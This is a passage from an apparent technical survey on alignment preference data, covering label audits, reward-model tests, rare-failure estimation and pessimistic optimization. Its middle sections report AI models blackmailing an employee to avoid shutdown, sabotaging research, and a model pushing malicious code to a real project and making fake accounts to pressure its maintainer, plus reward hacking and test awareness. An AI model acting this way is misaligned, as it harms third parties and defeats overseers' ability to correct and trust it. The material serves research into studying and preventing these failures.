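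Even an accurate count can overstate what a model learns. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, trained a small add-on that adjusts interpretable features inside a frozen model to fit UltraFeedback's preferences. They then switched off its adjustments to one group of features at a time. In the larger of their two models, the average style or formatting feature contributed nearly six times as much to the fit as the average ethics, safety or honesty feature. The add-on also reduced that model's score on a math test from 76 percent to zero, so it may not have learned the way ordinary preference training does. But the result is a reason to test what a model has learned from safety records rather than infer it from their number.

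### Checking the labels

A label in HH shows which response was less harmful, but both may have been bad. Chehbouni and colleagues read a random tenth of the 42,000 winning responses in the harmless part. They judged only 11.8 percent acceptable, meaning the model refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. Another 43.7 percent were harmful and had won only because the alternative was worse. The remaining 44.5 percent were harmless because the model had failed, such as by repeating the question or producing nonsense.

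If those shares hold for the whole harmless part, it contains only about 5,000 examples of the behavior Anthropic wanted. The other comparisons are still valid, since a less harmful answer is better than a more harmful one. But in nearly half of them, the preferred answer was incompetent, and a reward model may learn to reward incompetence.

The figures depend on who reads the responses. *SEAL* classes 94 percent of HH's winning responses as harmless, which leaves 6 percent that are not. Chehbouni and colleagues' figures imply that at least 11 percent of winning responses across the whole dataset are not harmless, even if every one in the helpful part is harmless. Each conversation in their audit was read by only one researcher, so the audit doesn't measure how often the researchers would have agreed with one another.

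Labels can also be wrong in a consistent direction. LMArena is a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers. By count, its data has excellent coverage of refusals, since 16 percent of pairs differ in whether the model refuses. But Movva and colleagues found that refusing lowers the predicted win rate by 31 points, and that voters often chose unsafe content over a correct refusal. In HH, by contrast, going along with violent or illegal requests lowers the win rate by 14 points. Developers commonly mix the two datasets, which gives the reward model conflicting evidence.

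Lyu and Rahmani's October 2026 audit shows how unstable AI labelers' labels can be. A language model fills in a form about each prompt and response, including whether the prompt is a request for step-by-step instructions and whether the response is a refusal. Eight written rules turn the answers into a verdict such as "justified refusal" or "harmful compliance", and a fixed ranking of verdicts determines which response is preferred. The form is kept, so an auditor who disagrees with a label can find the answer or rule responsible.

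In the first version, the model read each prompt together with one response. In 291 of 481 pairs, it described the same prompt differently depending on the response. Lyu and Rahmani then had it read each prompt once, without a response. Of the 465 pairs that still received a label, 65 now had the opposite winner, although the rules had not changed. The table compares these final labels with four other ways of labeling the same 465 pairs.

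| Other way of labeling | Same winner | Opposite winner | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompt with each response | 400 | 65 | 0 |
| A second language model reads the prompt | 409 | 46 | 10 |
| A third language model reads the prompt | 396 | 40 | 29 |
| The original model judges directly, without the rules | 350 | 93 | 22 |

The reversals show that between 9 and 20 percent of the labels depended on a choice that a user of the dataset would normally never hear about, but they don't show which labels are right. The rate may be different elsewhere, because the pairs use a selected set of prompts on sensitive topics and harmless lookalikes.

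Lyu and Rahmani also compared the model's descriptions of 200 prompts with the majority view of six people. For eight prompts, the model offered support or declined instead of filling in the form. All eight were among the 22 prompts marked as harmful requests about self-harm. A pipeline that drops unusable forms would have a 96 percent success rate but lose more than a third of the prompts in one of the most serious classes.

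The form covers only what its designers thought of. The contracts request, for example, is benign by topic, so a response that lists the duplicates and asks before deleting anything and a response that deletes everything and reports what it did would probably both count as helpful compliance. The two would tie, and the pair would get no label.

### Random errors and hidden consequences

Random labeling errors reduce a reward model's accuracy only a little. When Shen and colleagues randomly reversed 30 percent of the labels in each dataset, the reward models still reached 79 to 95 percent of their best accuracy. The models' predicted probabilities moved toward 50 percent, but they usually still gave the better response a slightly higher probability.

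Random label errors can leave the ranking of two responses intact, but this is less reassuring in a high-stakes situation. Suppose labelers prefer asking to archiving 95 percent of the time, a reward difference of 2.9. If 30 percent of the labels are reversed at random, 68 percent of records still prefer asking, but the reward difference falls to 0.75. A reward model trained on either set ranks the two responses correctly, so its accuracy on this comparison is the same. But if the reference policy was equally likely to ask and to archive, and $\beta$ is 0.5, the trained policy archives 0.3 percent of the time with the clean labels and 18 percent of the time with the noisy ones.

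Errors that all point the same way are worse, and they are likely when labelers can't see what a response will do. Suppose they see the request and the agent's two final messages, but have to scroll through the inbox to find the legal notice. Those who find it prefer asking 95 percent of the time. Those who don't find it think they are judging an ordinary request, and prefer asking only 30 percent of the time because it leaves the job unfinished. If $q$ is the share who find the notice, the share of verdicts for asking is

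$$0.95\,q + 0.30\,(1-q)$$

With $q = 0.2$, 43 percent of verdicts favor asking, so most favor the wrong response. Asking gets a majority only if at least 31 percent of labelers find the notice. Collecting 10,000 verdicts instead of 100 makes the reward model more likely to score the wrong response higher.

Coverage measures do not detect this. The density ratio and the feature-covariance norm do not depend on the verdicts, so both would improve with every uninformed judgment. Even if uninformed labelers guessed, the preference for asking would shrink in proportion to $q$, and the number of labels needed to detect it would grow roughly as $1/q^2$. With $q = 0.1$, a hundred labels would provide about as much evidence as one informed label.

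An auditor can test whether labelers understood the stakes by telling new labelers the consequences and having them relabel a sample. If people who know about the court case reverse many of the original verdicts, the records cover everyday requests that happen to have a legal notice attached. Labels have the same problem when the labeler reads the notice but doesn't know what a legal hold requires, so some classes need expert labelers.

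### Testing the trained models

Testing can show whether gaps in the records and errors in the labels have affected the models. The basic test for a reward model measures how often it prefers the better response in each class of situation. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on LMArena's votes and tested it on RewardBench 2, where random guessing is right 25 percent of the time. The model was right on only 8.9 percent of the safety questions, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers.

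They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs in which a refusal had most clearly lost to unsafe content. Accuracy on safety rose to 46.2 percent, still below half, with no significant change elsewhere. The dataset already contained the relevant comparisons, and correcting their labels was enough for a large improvement.

Some benchmarks leave these classes out. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) describes a test set of 16,038 human preferences from over 6,000 people, with prompts in more than 121 languages. An automatic filter removed conversations that might be harmful. This is a reasonable precaution in a public dataset, but it means a high score is little evidence of how a reward model handles harmful requests.

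The test pairs should also include the worst actions the agent's tools allow, even if nobody has seen the agent take them, because a reward model that ranks asking above archiving may still score deleting highest.

An auditor may also be able to read some of a reward model's preferences directly. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features, many with a plain-language description. For example, one feature responds to ethical considerations such as privacy. An auditor could look for a feature that responds to irreversible actions and check that its weight is negative. But the descriptions come from texts that activate each feature, so a feature that rarely activates may never get one.

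Testing the final policy can reveal effects that the reward model's accuracy does not show. Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small models on HH with DPO. After training on only the helpful part, their GPT-2 model refused almost none of the unsafe requests in a standard test. After training on all of HH, it refused 61 percent of them, but it also refused 34 percent of the safe ones. The word "sorry" appeared in 20 percent of its responses, up from 0.1 percent. This is probably because the model had failed to understand the request in many of the preferred responses.

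Refusal rates also varied by group. The model refused 92 percent of safe requests that mentioned African Americans and about 20 percent of those that mentioned older people. Words for some groups appear mostly in HH's harmless part, next to hostile requests, while "old" and "young" appear more in the helpful part. Removing all records whose prompts contained such words lowered the refusal rate to 23 percent for safe requests, but also to 49 percent for unsafe ones. The audit had already found this imbalance in the data, but only testing the model showed how much it affected refusals.

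### Estimating rare failures

These tests measure failures that happen often enough to be counted. When failures are rare, checking a single response per situation can make a model look safer than it is. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6 percent of the requests, but over 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1 to 27 percent.

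Part of that rise could come from errors by the automatic judge that classified the answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63 percent of requests would show a failure even if the model never failed. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. For any estimate near $10^{-4}$, the judge's false-alarm rate has to be well below that, or the estimate will mostly reflect the judge's errors.

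Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples with importance sampling. They draw responses from a second model $q$, similar to the original model $\pi$ but more likely to fail, and weight each failure by how much rarer it is under the original:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

Here $h(y_i)$ is 1 if response $y_i$ is a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose the email agent deletes the contracts once in 10,000 runs, and the second model deletes them in half of its runs. Of 500 samples from the second model, about 250 are deletions, each with a weight of $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$. The estimate is $250\times0.0002/500 = 0.0001$, with a standard error of about 4 percent of its value. Five hundred samples from the original agent would have a 95 percent chance of containing no deletions.

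In this idealized case, ordinary sampling would need about five million runs to be as precise. In practice, the reduction is much smaller because failures take many forms and their weights differ widely. On their benchmarks, Angell and colleagues matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and report estimating probabilities on the order of $10^{-4}$ from 500 samples. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) had already found that importance sampling outperformed both ordinary sampling and a method that extrapolates from the model's internal numbers in small models.

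Importance sampling requires a second model that can produce every failure the original can. If the second model deletes messages but never shortens how long the server keeps them, the estimate leaves out the retention failures, and an auditor can't detect the omission from the samples. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing the two models, so that the second can produce anything the original can, though perhaps very rarely.

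The evidence is also weaker at the lowest probabilities. The paper checks its estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which contain on average one failure if the true rate is $10^{-4}$, and it excludes requests with no observed failures from the comparison. It also reports estimates as low as $10^{-12}$, which no feasible amount of ordinary sampling could confirm.

Angell and colleagues found that rewording requests in ordinary ways often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an auditor needs estimates for many versions of each situation. If a share $s$ of versions has a failure probability above some limit, the chance that $n$ requests include at least one of them is $1-(1-s)^n$. If $s$ is 0.1 percent, the chance for 1,000 requests is 63 percent. The formula predicted results on unseen wordings well, but those were rewordings of the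 same 309 requests, so it was not tested on new kinds of situation.

The method requires access to the model's parameters, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies. For an agent, the importance weights multiply across steps, just as density ratios do for whole runs, so a few runs may determine the estimate.

Eshra and colleagues need only the ability to send prompts and read the replies. They divide a rare event into a series of less rare ones. To estimate how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes at least 6,000 tokens, they began with 1,000 prompts and found the length that the longest tenth of replies exceeded, which was 492 tokens. They then generated prompts that all produced replies above that length, and found that a tenth of those replies exceeded 1,022 tokens. A tenth of the next group exceeded 2,243, and about 23 percent of the last group reached 6,000. The estimate is

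$$0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.233 \approx 2.3\times10^{-4}$$

and it took 3,700 prompts. An estimate of similar precision from ordinary sampling would take many times more.

This works because length varies by degree, so each stage can move a step closer to the target. Deleting a folder is closer to all-or-nothing. An auditor would have to invent a scale, perhaps the number of messages the agent removes without asking, and hope that moderate cases lead toward severe ones. Eshra and colleagues tested only very long and very repetitive replies. Their prompts were artificial strings of tokens, and changing how they generated the strings changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. They present the results as a way to compare models under controlled conditions, not as rates to expect in use.

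Forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues extend such estimates to queries that nobody has tested. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* explains that these forecasts are based on a pattern in which the logarithm of the highest failure probability follows a power law as the number of queries grows. Suppose the highest probability is $10^{-8}$ among 100 queries and $10^{-6}$ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk in size by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it shrinks by a quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries, the highest probability among a million queries is about $10^{-2.5}$, or one in 300.

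It is unclear how general the pattern is. The forum post *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* suggests that it may reflect how harmful the prompts in a particular dataset are more than how a model behaves in a given situation. Angell and colleagues add that Jones and colleagues saved computation by using the probability of one prewritten response as a stand-in for all harmful ones. Importance sampling could supply better inputs for the same forecasts.

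Jones and colleagues also propose tracking the highest failure probability while a model is in use, which would make the forecasts less sensitive to changes in what people ask. For the email agent, the developer could record the probability of deletion in each real inbox, even when the agent chose something else. A rising maximum would alert the developer before the first deletion, even if they had not listed legal notices in advance. Someone would still have to check the inboxes with the highest probabilities and recognize which deletions would do harm.

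## What happened when alignment data left out agentic tool use

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether AI models would blackmail someone to prevent their own shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 percent of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. A longer account of the same research, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), traces the failure mainly to a gap in what the training data covered. Almost all of the data meant to make the Claude 4 models helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat that included no agentic tool use, in which a model acts through software instead of only replying.

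Like the agent in the contracts example, the model in the blackmail test handles a company's email. In one version, it is instructed to serve American interests. It finds messages showing that the company's leaders have approved a plan to wipe it, and that Kyle, the employee in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. The model can accept the decision, object to it, or threaten to expose Kyle. Models that chose blackmail often recognized that they were blackmailing him. One called it an "ethical gray area" and went ahead because a shutdown would end its work for American interests.

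Two similar tests use entirely fictional scenarios to give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Researchers call such staged opportunities honeypots.

### Three explanations

Kutasov and colleagues considered three possible causes. Alignment training might have accidentally rewarded such behavior, or training for other abilities might have generalized badly. A gap in the alignment data might also have left the model to fall back on pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learned to predict ordinary text. They concluded that this gap was largely responsible.

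The training objective gives no weight to situations missing from the alignment data, so it is unsurprising that the model falls back to some extent on what it learned in pretraining. Pretraining text includes many science fiction stories about AIs that behave badly. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model treated the blackmail prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and responded as the AI in such a story would.

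This idea was tested by changing the AI's name in the sabotage test. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude, though the rate was high under that name too. Alignment training seems to have become partly attached to the character called Claude.

In another experiment, they took a model that had only been pretrained and trained it on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories targeted blackmail or the other tests. They then gave this model and one that hadn't been trained on the stories the same ordinary chat training. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less often.

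Anthropic also ran a scaled-down version of its later training stages, focused on alignment data. The misalignment rate fell slightly, then leveled off early. If the alignment data had been rewarding blackmail, the rate should have risen.

That is good evidence against the first explanation but weaker evidence against the second. To rule out both, Kutasov and colleagues also point to reinforcement learning runs in which alignment kept improving. But those runs used only environments that target harmlessness, so they could not show whether training on, say, difficult coding tasks harms alignment. The story experiment has a similar weakness, because good stories might reduce blackmail whatever its cause. A more direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one with agentic alignment data and one without.

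### Training on situations close to the test

To fill the gap, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write tens of thousands of situations in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats is competing with a faster rival, and in emails, staff suggest sabotaging the rival.

They sampled responses to these situations and used a language model as a judge to discard any in which the model gave in to the temptation to misbehave. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts, totaling 30 million tokens. Although the training situations closely resembled the tests, the average misalignment rate on the three tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent.

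Better responses made a much larger difference. The researchers generated responses with added instructions, then removed the instructions before training. The most effective instructions were to consider the role of AI agents in the world, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. The judge again kept only responses that avoided the bait, but the ones it kept more often explained why the misbehavior would be wrong. Training on them cut the rate to about 3 percent. The pattern was similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so dataset size does not explain it.

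Some of the original responses ignored the chance to misbehave. A model could imitate those by doing its assigned task, without learning anything about sabotage. This may be why so many examples of correct behavior had so little effect.

The researchers also tried selecting responses with their preference model, the reward model they used for RLHF. This worked even less well than using the judge. They believe the preference model, like Claude itself, was poorly calibrated about what good behavior looks like in these situations.

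This part of the study bears most directly on preference data. It suggests that adding agentic situations to policy training is not enough if the old reward model still scores the responses. Filtering tests those scores only indirectly. A better test would compare the reward model's scores on pairs in which only one response takes the misaligned action the scenario invites.

### Training on advice

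The most efficient fix used situations that looked quite different from the tests. In the "difficult advice" dataset, as Kutasov and colleagues call it, the user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight.

In one example, a security architect for a power grid says that automated defenses need human approval before they affect more than 10 percent of the network, and that attackers are exploiting the delay. The architect asks whether to raise the limit to 20 or 25 percent. Claude declines to choose a number. It suggests automating defenses that are easy to reverse and requiring approval for any that could seriously disrupt service.

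Training on three million tokens of such advice matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of situations close to the tests. The table gives approximate rates for Claude Sonnet 4, averaged over the three tests.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Close to the tests, ordinary responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Close to the tests, better-reasoned responses | 29 million | 3% |
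| Close to the tests, better-reasoned responses | 85 million | 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | 1% |

The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behavior on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a broader range of failures. Training on data similar to the tests had not improved results on this kind of assessment.

The comparison does not show that distant situations are better in themselves, because the responses in the other datasets came from a different procedure. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice using the relevant part of its constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. Without that final rewrite, the misalignment rate was 19 percent, not much better than with no added training. Skipping an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised the rate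 only to 2 percent, an increase within the margin of error. The quality of the responses therefore accounted for most of the gain.

The advice was also closer to the tests than it looks. To create it, the researchers first gave Claude a summary of the behavior that worried them, a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked which principles in the constitution were relevant. The resulting conversations addressed the same problem as the tests, though they differed in format and in who faced the dilemma.

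### Documents and unused tools

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, written to resemble blog posts, podcast transcripts and other pretraining text. Training on a large set of these documents, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. This rate is not directly comparable to the three-test average in the table.

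About 12,000 of the stories showed characters handling ordinary problems well, for example by setting boundaries in a difficult conversation. Adding them to the other documents reduced misalignment by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers do not know whether this theme mattered or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked. In a separate experiment, models first trained on constitutional documents kept their advantage through reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

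A much simpler change was to add tool descriptions and more varied system prompts (the background instructions that come before a conversation) to existing chat environments. Most of these environments contained a harmful request or an attempt to get around the model's safety training. The researchers left the requests unchanged. The tools were never useful for the request, and a human user was always present.

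Scores on the honeypot tests then improved faster during training. Kutasov and colleagues call the effect substantial in their introduction but "small but significant" when they report the experiment. They changed the tool descriptions and system prompts at the same time, so how much each contributed is unclear. Together, the changes made existing environments more useful without any new requests.

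### Nearness and coverage

A density ratio for situations would rank the data close to the tests above the advice data. Situations in which an AI with a goal of its own can act unethically are common in the tests and absent from the advice data, so the ratio for the advice data would be infinite. Embedding distance would probably give the same ranking. Yet the advice data worked as well with a twenty-eighth of the tokens, so coverage must depend on more than closeness to the target situation.

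Shared features are a better explanation. If a model represents helping a user evade oversight much as it represents evading oversight on its own behalf, training on the first should affect the second, even though the situations look different. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but do not confirm it, because they measured behavior and not the model's internal features. Most of the training was also imitation of responses, which provides no pairs for computing the feature-covariance norm.

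The results also show that training to fix a problem can make the test that revealed it unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on situations close to the honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from its training data, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on that dataset.

This can be misleading. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of agentic dilemma, each with a misalignment rate of 22 percent, and the tests cover three of them. If training cuts the rate to 1 percent on those three and changes nothing else, the misalignment rate on the tests falls by about 95 percent, but the average over all ten kinds falls only from 22 to 15.7 percent. An auditor therefore needs some test situations that resemble the data used for the repair and some that differ from it.

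How far these findings extend to preference data is uncertain. Anthropic used its own models, tests and constitution, and ran most experiments on small and medium-sized models. Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from using the same prompts in reinforcement learning. But the main results come from demonstrations and documents rather than comparisons, so they do not show how many judgments about advice a reward model would need before it could score blackmail correctly.

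### Evidence from other models

Other researchers have found the same gap between chat and tool use. *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes models that refuse a harmful request in text while making the forbidden tool call. It also cites an earlier experiment in which a browser agent based on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviors, although the model refused the same requests in chat. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports that a model's refusal rate in text is a poor guide to how safely it acts. Stronger safety instructions narrowed the gap in every model tested but did not close it.

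There is less independent evidence that distant data can repair the problem. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trained several open models on plain-text refusals and then tested their tool calls. The training sometimes reduced harmful calls without affecting the harmless behavior tested, but it did not transfer cleanly in every model. The study was a pilot with one training run per model, and it taught refusals, whereas Anthropic's advice data taught reasons.

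Repeating the blackmail test has become less informative. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports a small rerun of the published blackmail and corporate espionage scenarios on four models from several companies, in which no model took a harmful action. The paper suggests that developers may now train against these scenarios, and it calls for harder and less public ones. Anthropic's main experiments avoided this problem by using models pretrained before the test was published.

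*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b before and after training on a constitution. Neither the original model nor the trained ones blackmailed anyone, so the test could not show an improvement. On one prompt, however, two of the trained models forwarded confidential documents to an outside address, while the original model declined. This is too little evidence to say that the training made leaks more common, though it may have.

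Anthropic has since searched more broadly for failures in simulated workplaces. It found agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabeling a transcript and coaching a human who was acting on the agent's behalf. A perfect score on the blackmail test is little evidence that a model would avoid any of these behaviors.

### The Mythos 5 incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model released after the study, on a cybersecurity challenge. The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorized actions outside the simulation that affected real people or organizations.

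In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. According to The Record, the institute also acknowledged that its test design had partly enabled the incident.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident with simulated tool results. During a long task, software periodically replaces a model's history with a summary. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly when asked whether an attack would do harm and was out of scope. But with 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK",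 it still continued in 3 of 25.

A developer who only asked the model questions would have missed the danger. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may generalize less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. This resembles the earlier gap between chat and tool use, but the researchers lacked the training details needed to check their explanation.

They also propose a cause closer to the second explanation for the blackmail. Mythos 5 often had bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that would let the attack continue. If the model had merely been confused by an unfamiliar situation,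 it should have made errors in both directions, so Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded conclusions that helped it finish its task. If so, adding alignment data might not be enough while other training keeps rewarding the same habit. Kutasov and colleagues also caution that their methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards.

To see how common the behavior was, the AISI team created 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 percent of runs, compared with 32 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 1 percent for Claude Opus 5 and none for Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.5 also made no attempts, but when it stopped short of an attack, it did so mainly because of practical obstacles rather than the harm or the rules. Its score may therefore partly reflect how difficult the attacks were.

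The improvement in newer Claude models is also hard to interpret. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 percent of the runs examined, while the newer models considered this much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of testing explains the change. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. If the newer models behave well because they recognize the test, their low failure rates may not hold in real use.

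## Pessimistic optimization when coverage fails

A developer who finds a gap in a preference dataset may not be able to fill it soon. Pessimistic optimization changes the training instead, so that the model avoids responses that the dataset barely covers.

Pessimistic optimization is a way to counter overoptimization. Huang and colleagues produced severe overoptimization when they used DPO to train a one-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. With $\beta = 0.05$, a standard setting, GPT-4o preferred the model's summaries to a baseline's 55.8 percent of the time after one pass through the data and 38 percent after four. With $\beta = 0.005$, the win rate was 14.7 percent after one pass and 0.5 percent after four.

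### Bad luck with rare responses

Overoptimization can begin with one mistaken judgment. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) studies this in a three-armed bandit, a problem with one situation and three possible responses. To apply this to the contracts request, suppose that asking first and listing the duplicates each have a true reward of 1, and deleting has a reward of 0. Each of $N$ comparisons has a $1/N$ chance of comparing asking with deleting, and otherwise compares asking with listing.

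The dataset then has at least a 37 percent chance of containing exactly one comparison that involves deletion. Under the Bradley-Terry model, deletion wins that comparison with probability $\sigma(-1)$, or 27 percent. The only judgment about deletion is therefore wrong in about one dataset in ten.

DPO lowers its loss on this record by making deletion more probable relative to asking. No other record involves deletion, so no other term in the loss counteracts this. Changing $\beta$ changes how steeply the loss falls, but not its direction. Rashidinejad and Tian limit the difference between the log-probabilities of two responses to 1, and only this limit stops the increase. In one version of the example, the initial model is already the best policy within that limit and deletes 16 percent of the time. After training, it deletes 33 percent of the time, and its average true reward falls from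 0.84 to 0.67.

Rashidinejad and Tian call this Type I reward hacking, in which training promotes a poor response that looks good by chance. In Type II reward hacking, training suppresses a good response that looks bad by chance. Suppose alerting the lawyers is the only response with a reward of 1, and the initial model alerts them 58 percent of the time. If that response appears in one comparison and loses, DPO reduces its probability to 33 percent. This too happens in about one dataset in ten.

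Labelers make fewer such mistakes when the true difference in reward is large. With a difference of 5, they choose the worse response only 0.7 percent of the time. But if a dataset contains 1,000 bad responses that each appear in one comparison, labelers will still prefer about seven of them. The number will be higher if labelers cannot see the consequences, as with a legal notice buried in the inbox.

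### Why a KL penalty is not enough

The KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of the density ratio. It also measures distance from the reference policy, which may not have generated the data. In the Type I example, training roughly doubles the probability of deletion, a modest change from the initial model. But with 1,000 comparisons, only one of the 2,000 responses in the data is a deletion, so deletion is about 670 times as frequent under the trained policy as in the data.

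Even when the reference policy did generate the data, there may be no good choice of $\beta$. Huang and colleagues show this with an example that fits the contracts request. Suppose the reference policy asks 50 percent of the time, archives 49 percent, and alerts the lawyers or deletes 0.5 percent each. The developer has 100 comparisons and is choosing between two reward models:

| Response | Correct reward model | Wrong reward model |
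|---|---|---|
| Ask | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Archive | 0 | 0 |
| Alert the lawyers | 1 | 0 |
| Delete | 0 | 1 |

There is a 13 percent chance that the 200 sampled responses include neither an alert nor a deletion. Both reward models then fit the data equally well, and the developer may pick the wrong one. The policy that maximizes the wrong model's scores under a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ deletes 60 percent of the time. Its average true reward is 0.20, below the reference policy's 0.255.

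A larger $\beta$ makes deletion less common but keeps the policy archiving. No value of $\beta$ makes it ask more than about 83 percent of the time. For a slightly more elaborate version, Huang and colleagues prove that, with a fixed probability, the loss compared with always asking is at least on the order of $1/\log n$ for $n$ comparisons, whatever $\beta$ is. At that rate, going from a thousand comparisons to a million only halves the loss.

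### The lowest plausible reward

A pessimistic developer would keep both reward models and judge each policy by whichever gives it the lower score. Always deleting scores 0 under the correct model, and always alerting the lawyers scores 0 under the wrong one. Always asking scores 0.5 under both, so it is the safer choice. In general, let $\mathcal{R}_D$ be the set of reward models that fit the data about as well as the best one. The pessimistic policy is

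$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}_D}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[r]\Big)$$

Subtracting the average reward of a baseline policy is necessary because comparisons determine only differences in reward.

If the true reward is in $\mathcal{R}_D$, a policy's true advantage over the baseline is at least its lowest score. As with the lowered estimates described earlier, the data therefore need to cover only one good policy well for the guarantee to hold.

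The minimum is easy to compute if the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao used this case in 2023 to design a pessimistic algorithm for preference data. The plausible weights form an ellipsoid around the best estimate, and the lowest score in it is the estimated score minus a multiple of the feature-covariance norm:

$$\text{score}(\pi) = \hat r(\pi) - b\,\|z_\pi\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}$$

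Here $\hat r(\pi)$ is the estimated advantage over the baseline, $z_\pi$ is the difference between the policy's average features and the baseline's, and $b$ is the size of the ellipsoid.

In the earlier example with features for finishing the task and for irreversibility, comparing archiving with asking gave a norm of 1, and comparing deleting with asking gave a norm of about 10. Suppose the reward model scores archiving 1.5 points below asking and deleting 3 points above it. With $b = 0.4$, the pessimistic scores are 0 for asking, $-1.9$ for archiving and $-1$ for deleting, so asking scores highest. With $b = 0.2$, deleting scores highest, at 1. The theory gives a value of $b$ that is large enough with high probability, provided the features capture everything that affects the reward.

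### Adversarial rewards and imitation

For a large neural network, nobody can list all the reward models that fit the data. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, replace the set with a cost for fitting badly. In their method, an adversary chooses a reward model that gives the policy a low score, but the reward model also has to predict the labelers' choices:

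$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{r}\;\Big\{\mathcal{L}(r) + \eta\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)\Big\}$$

$\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the usual loss on the comparisons, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the pessimism. The adversary can lower the score of a response that hardly appears in the data with little effect on $\mathcal{L}(r)$, but lowering the score of a well-covered response raises $\mathcal{L}(r)$.

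This is still hard to compute, so they reverse the order and choose the reward model before the policy. The problem then simplifies to the DPO loss plus an imitation term:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\,\log\frac{q_{\pi}(y_w)}{q_{\pi}(y_l)}\right) - \eta\beta\log\pi(y_w)$$

The second term is the ordinary loss for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the winning response, so researchers call the method DPO+SFT. Developers had already used similar combinations without this justification.

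Liu and colleagues illustrate the benefit of adding an imitation term with three responses and one record, in which $a$ beats $b$. DPO reaches its minimum loss whenever $b$ has probability zero, so it may return a policy that gives half its probability to $c$, the worst response. With the imitation term, the loss also falls as $a$ becomes more probable, so the only optimal policy always chooses $a$. In experiments with 7-billion-parameter chat models, the added term reduced overoptimization and gave better results than DPO on two chat benchmarks.

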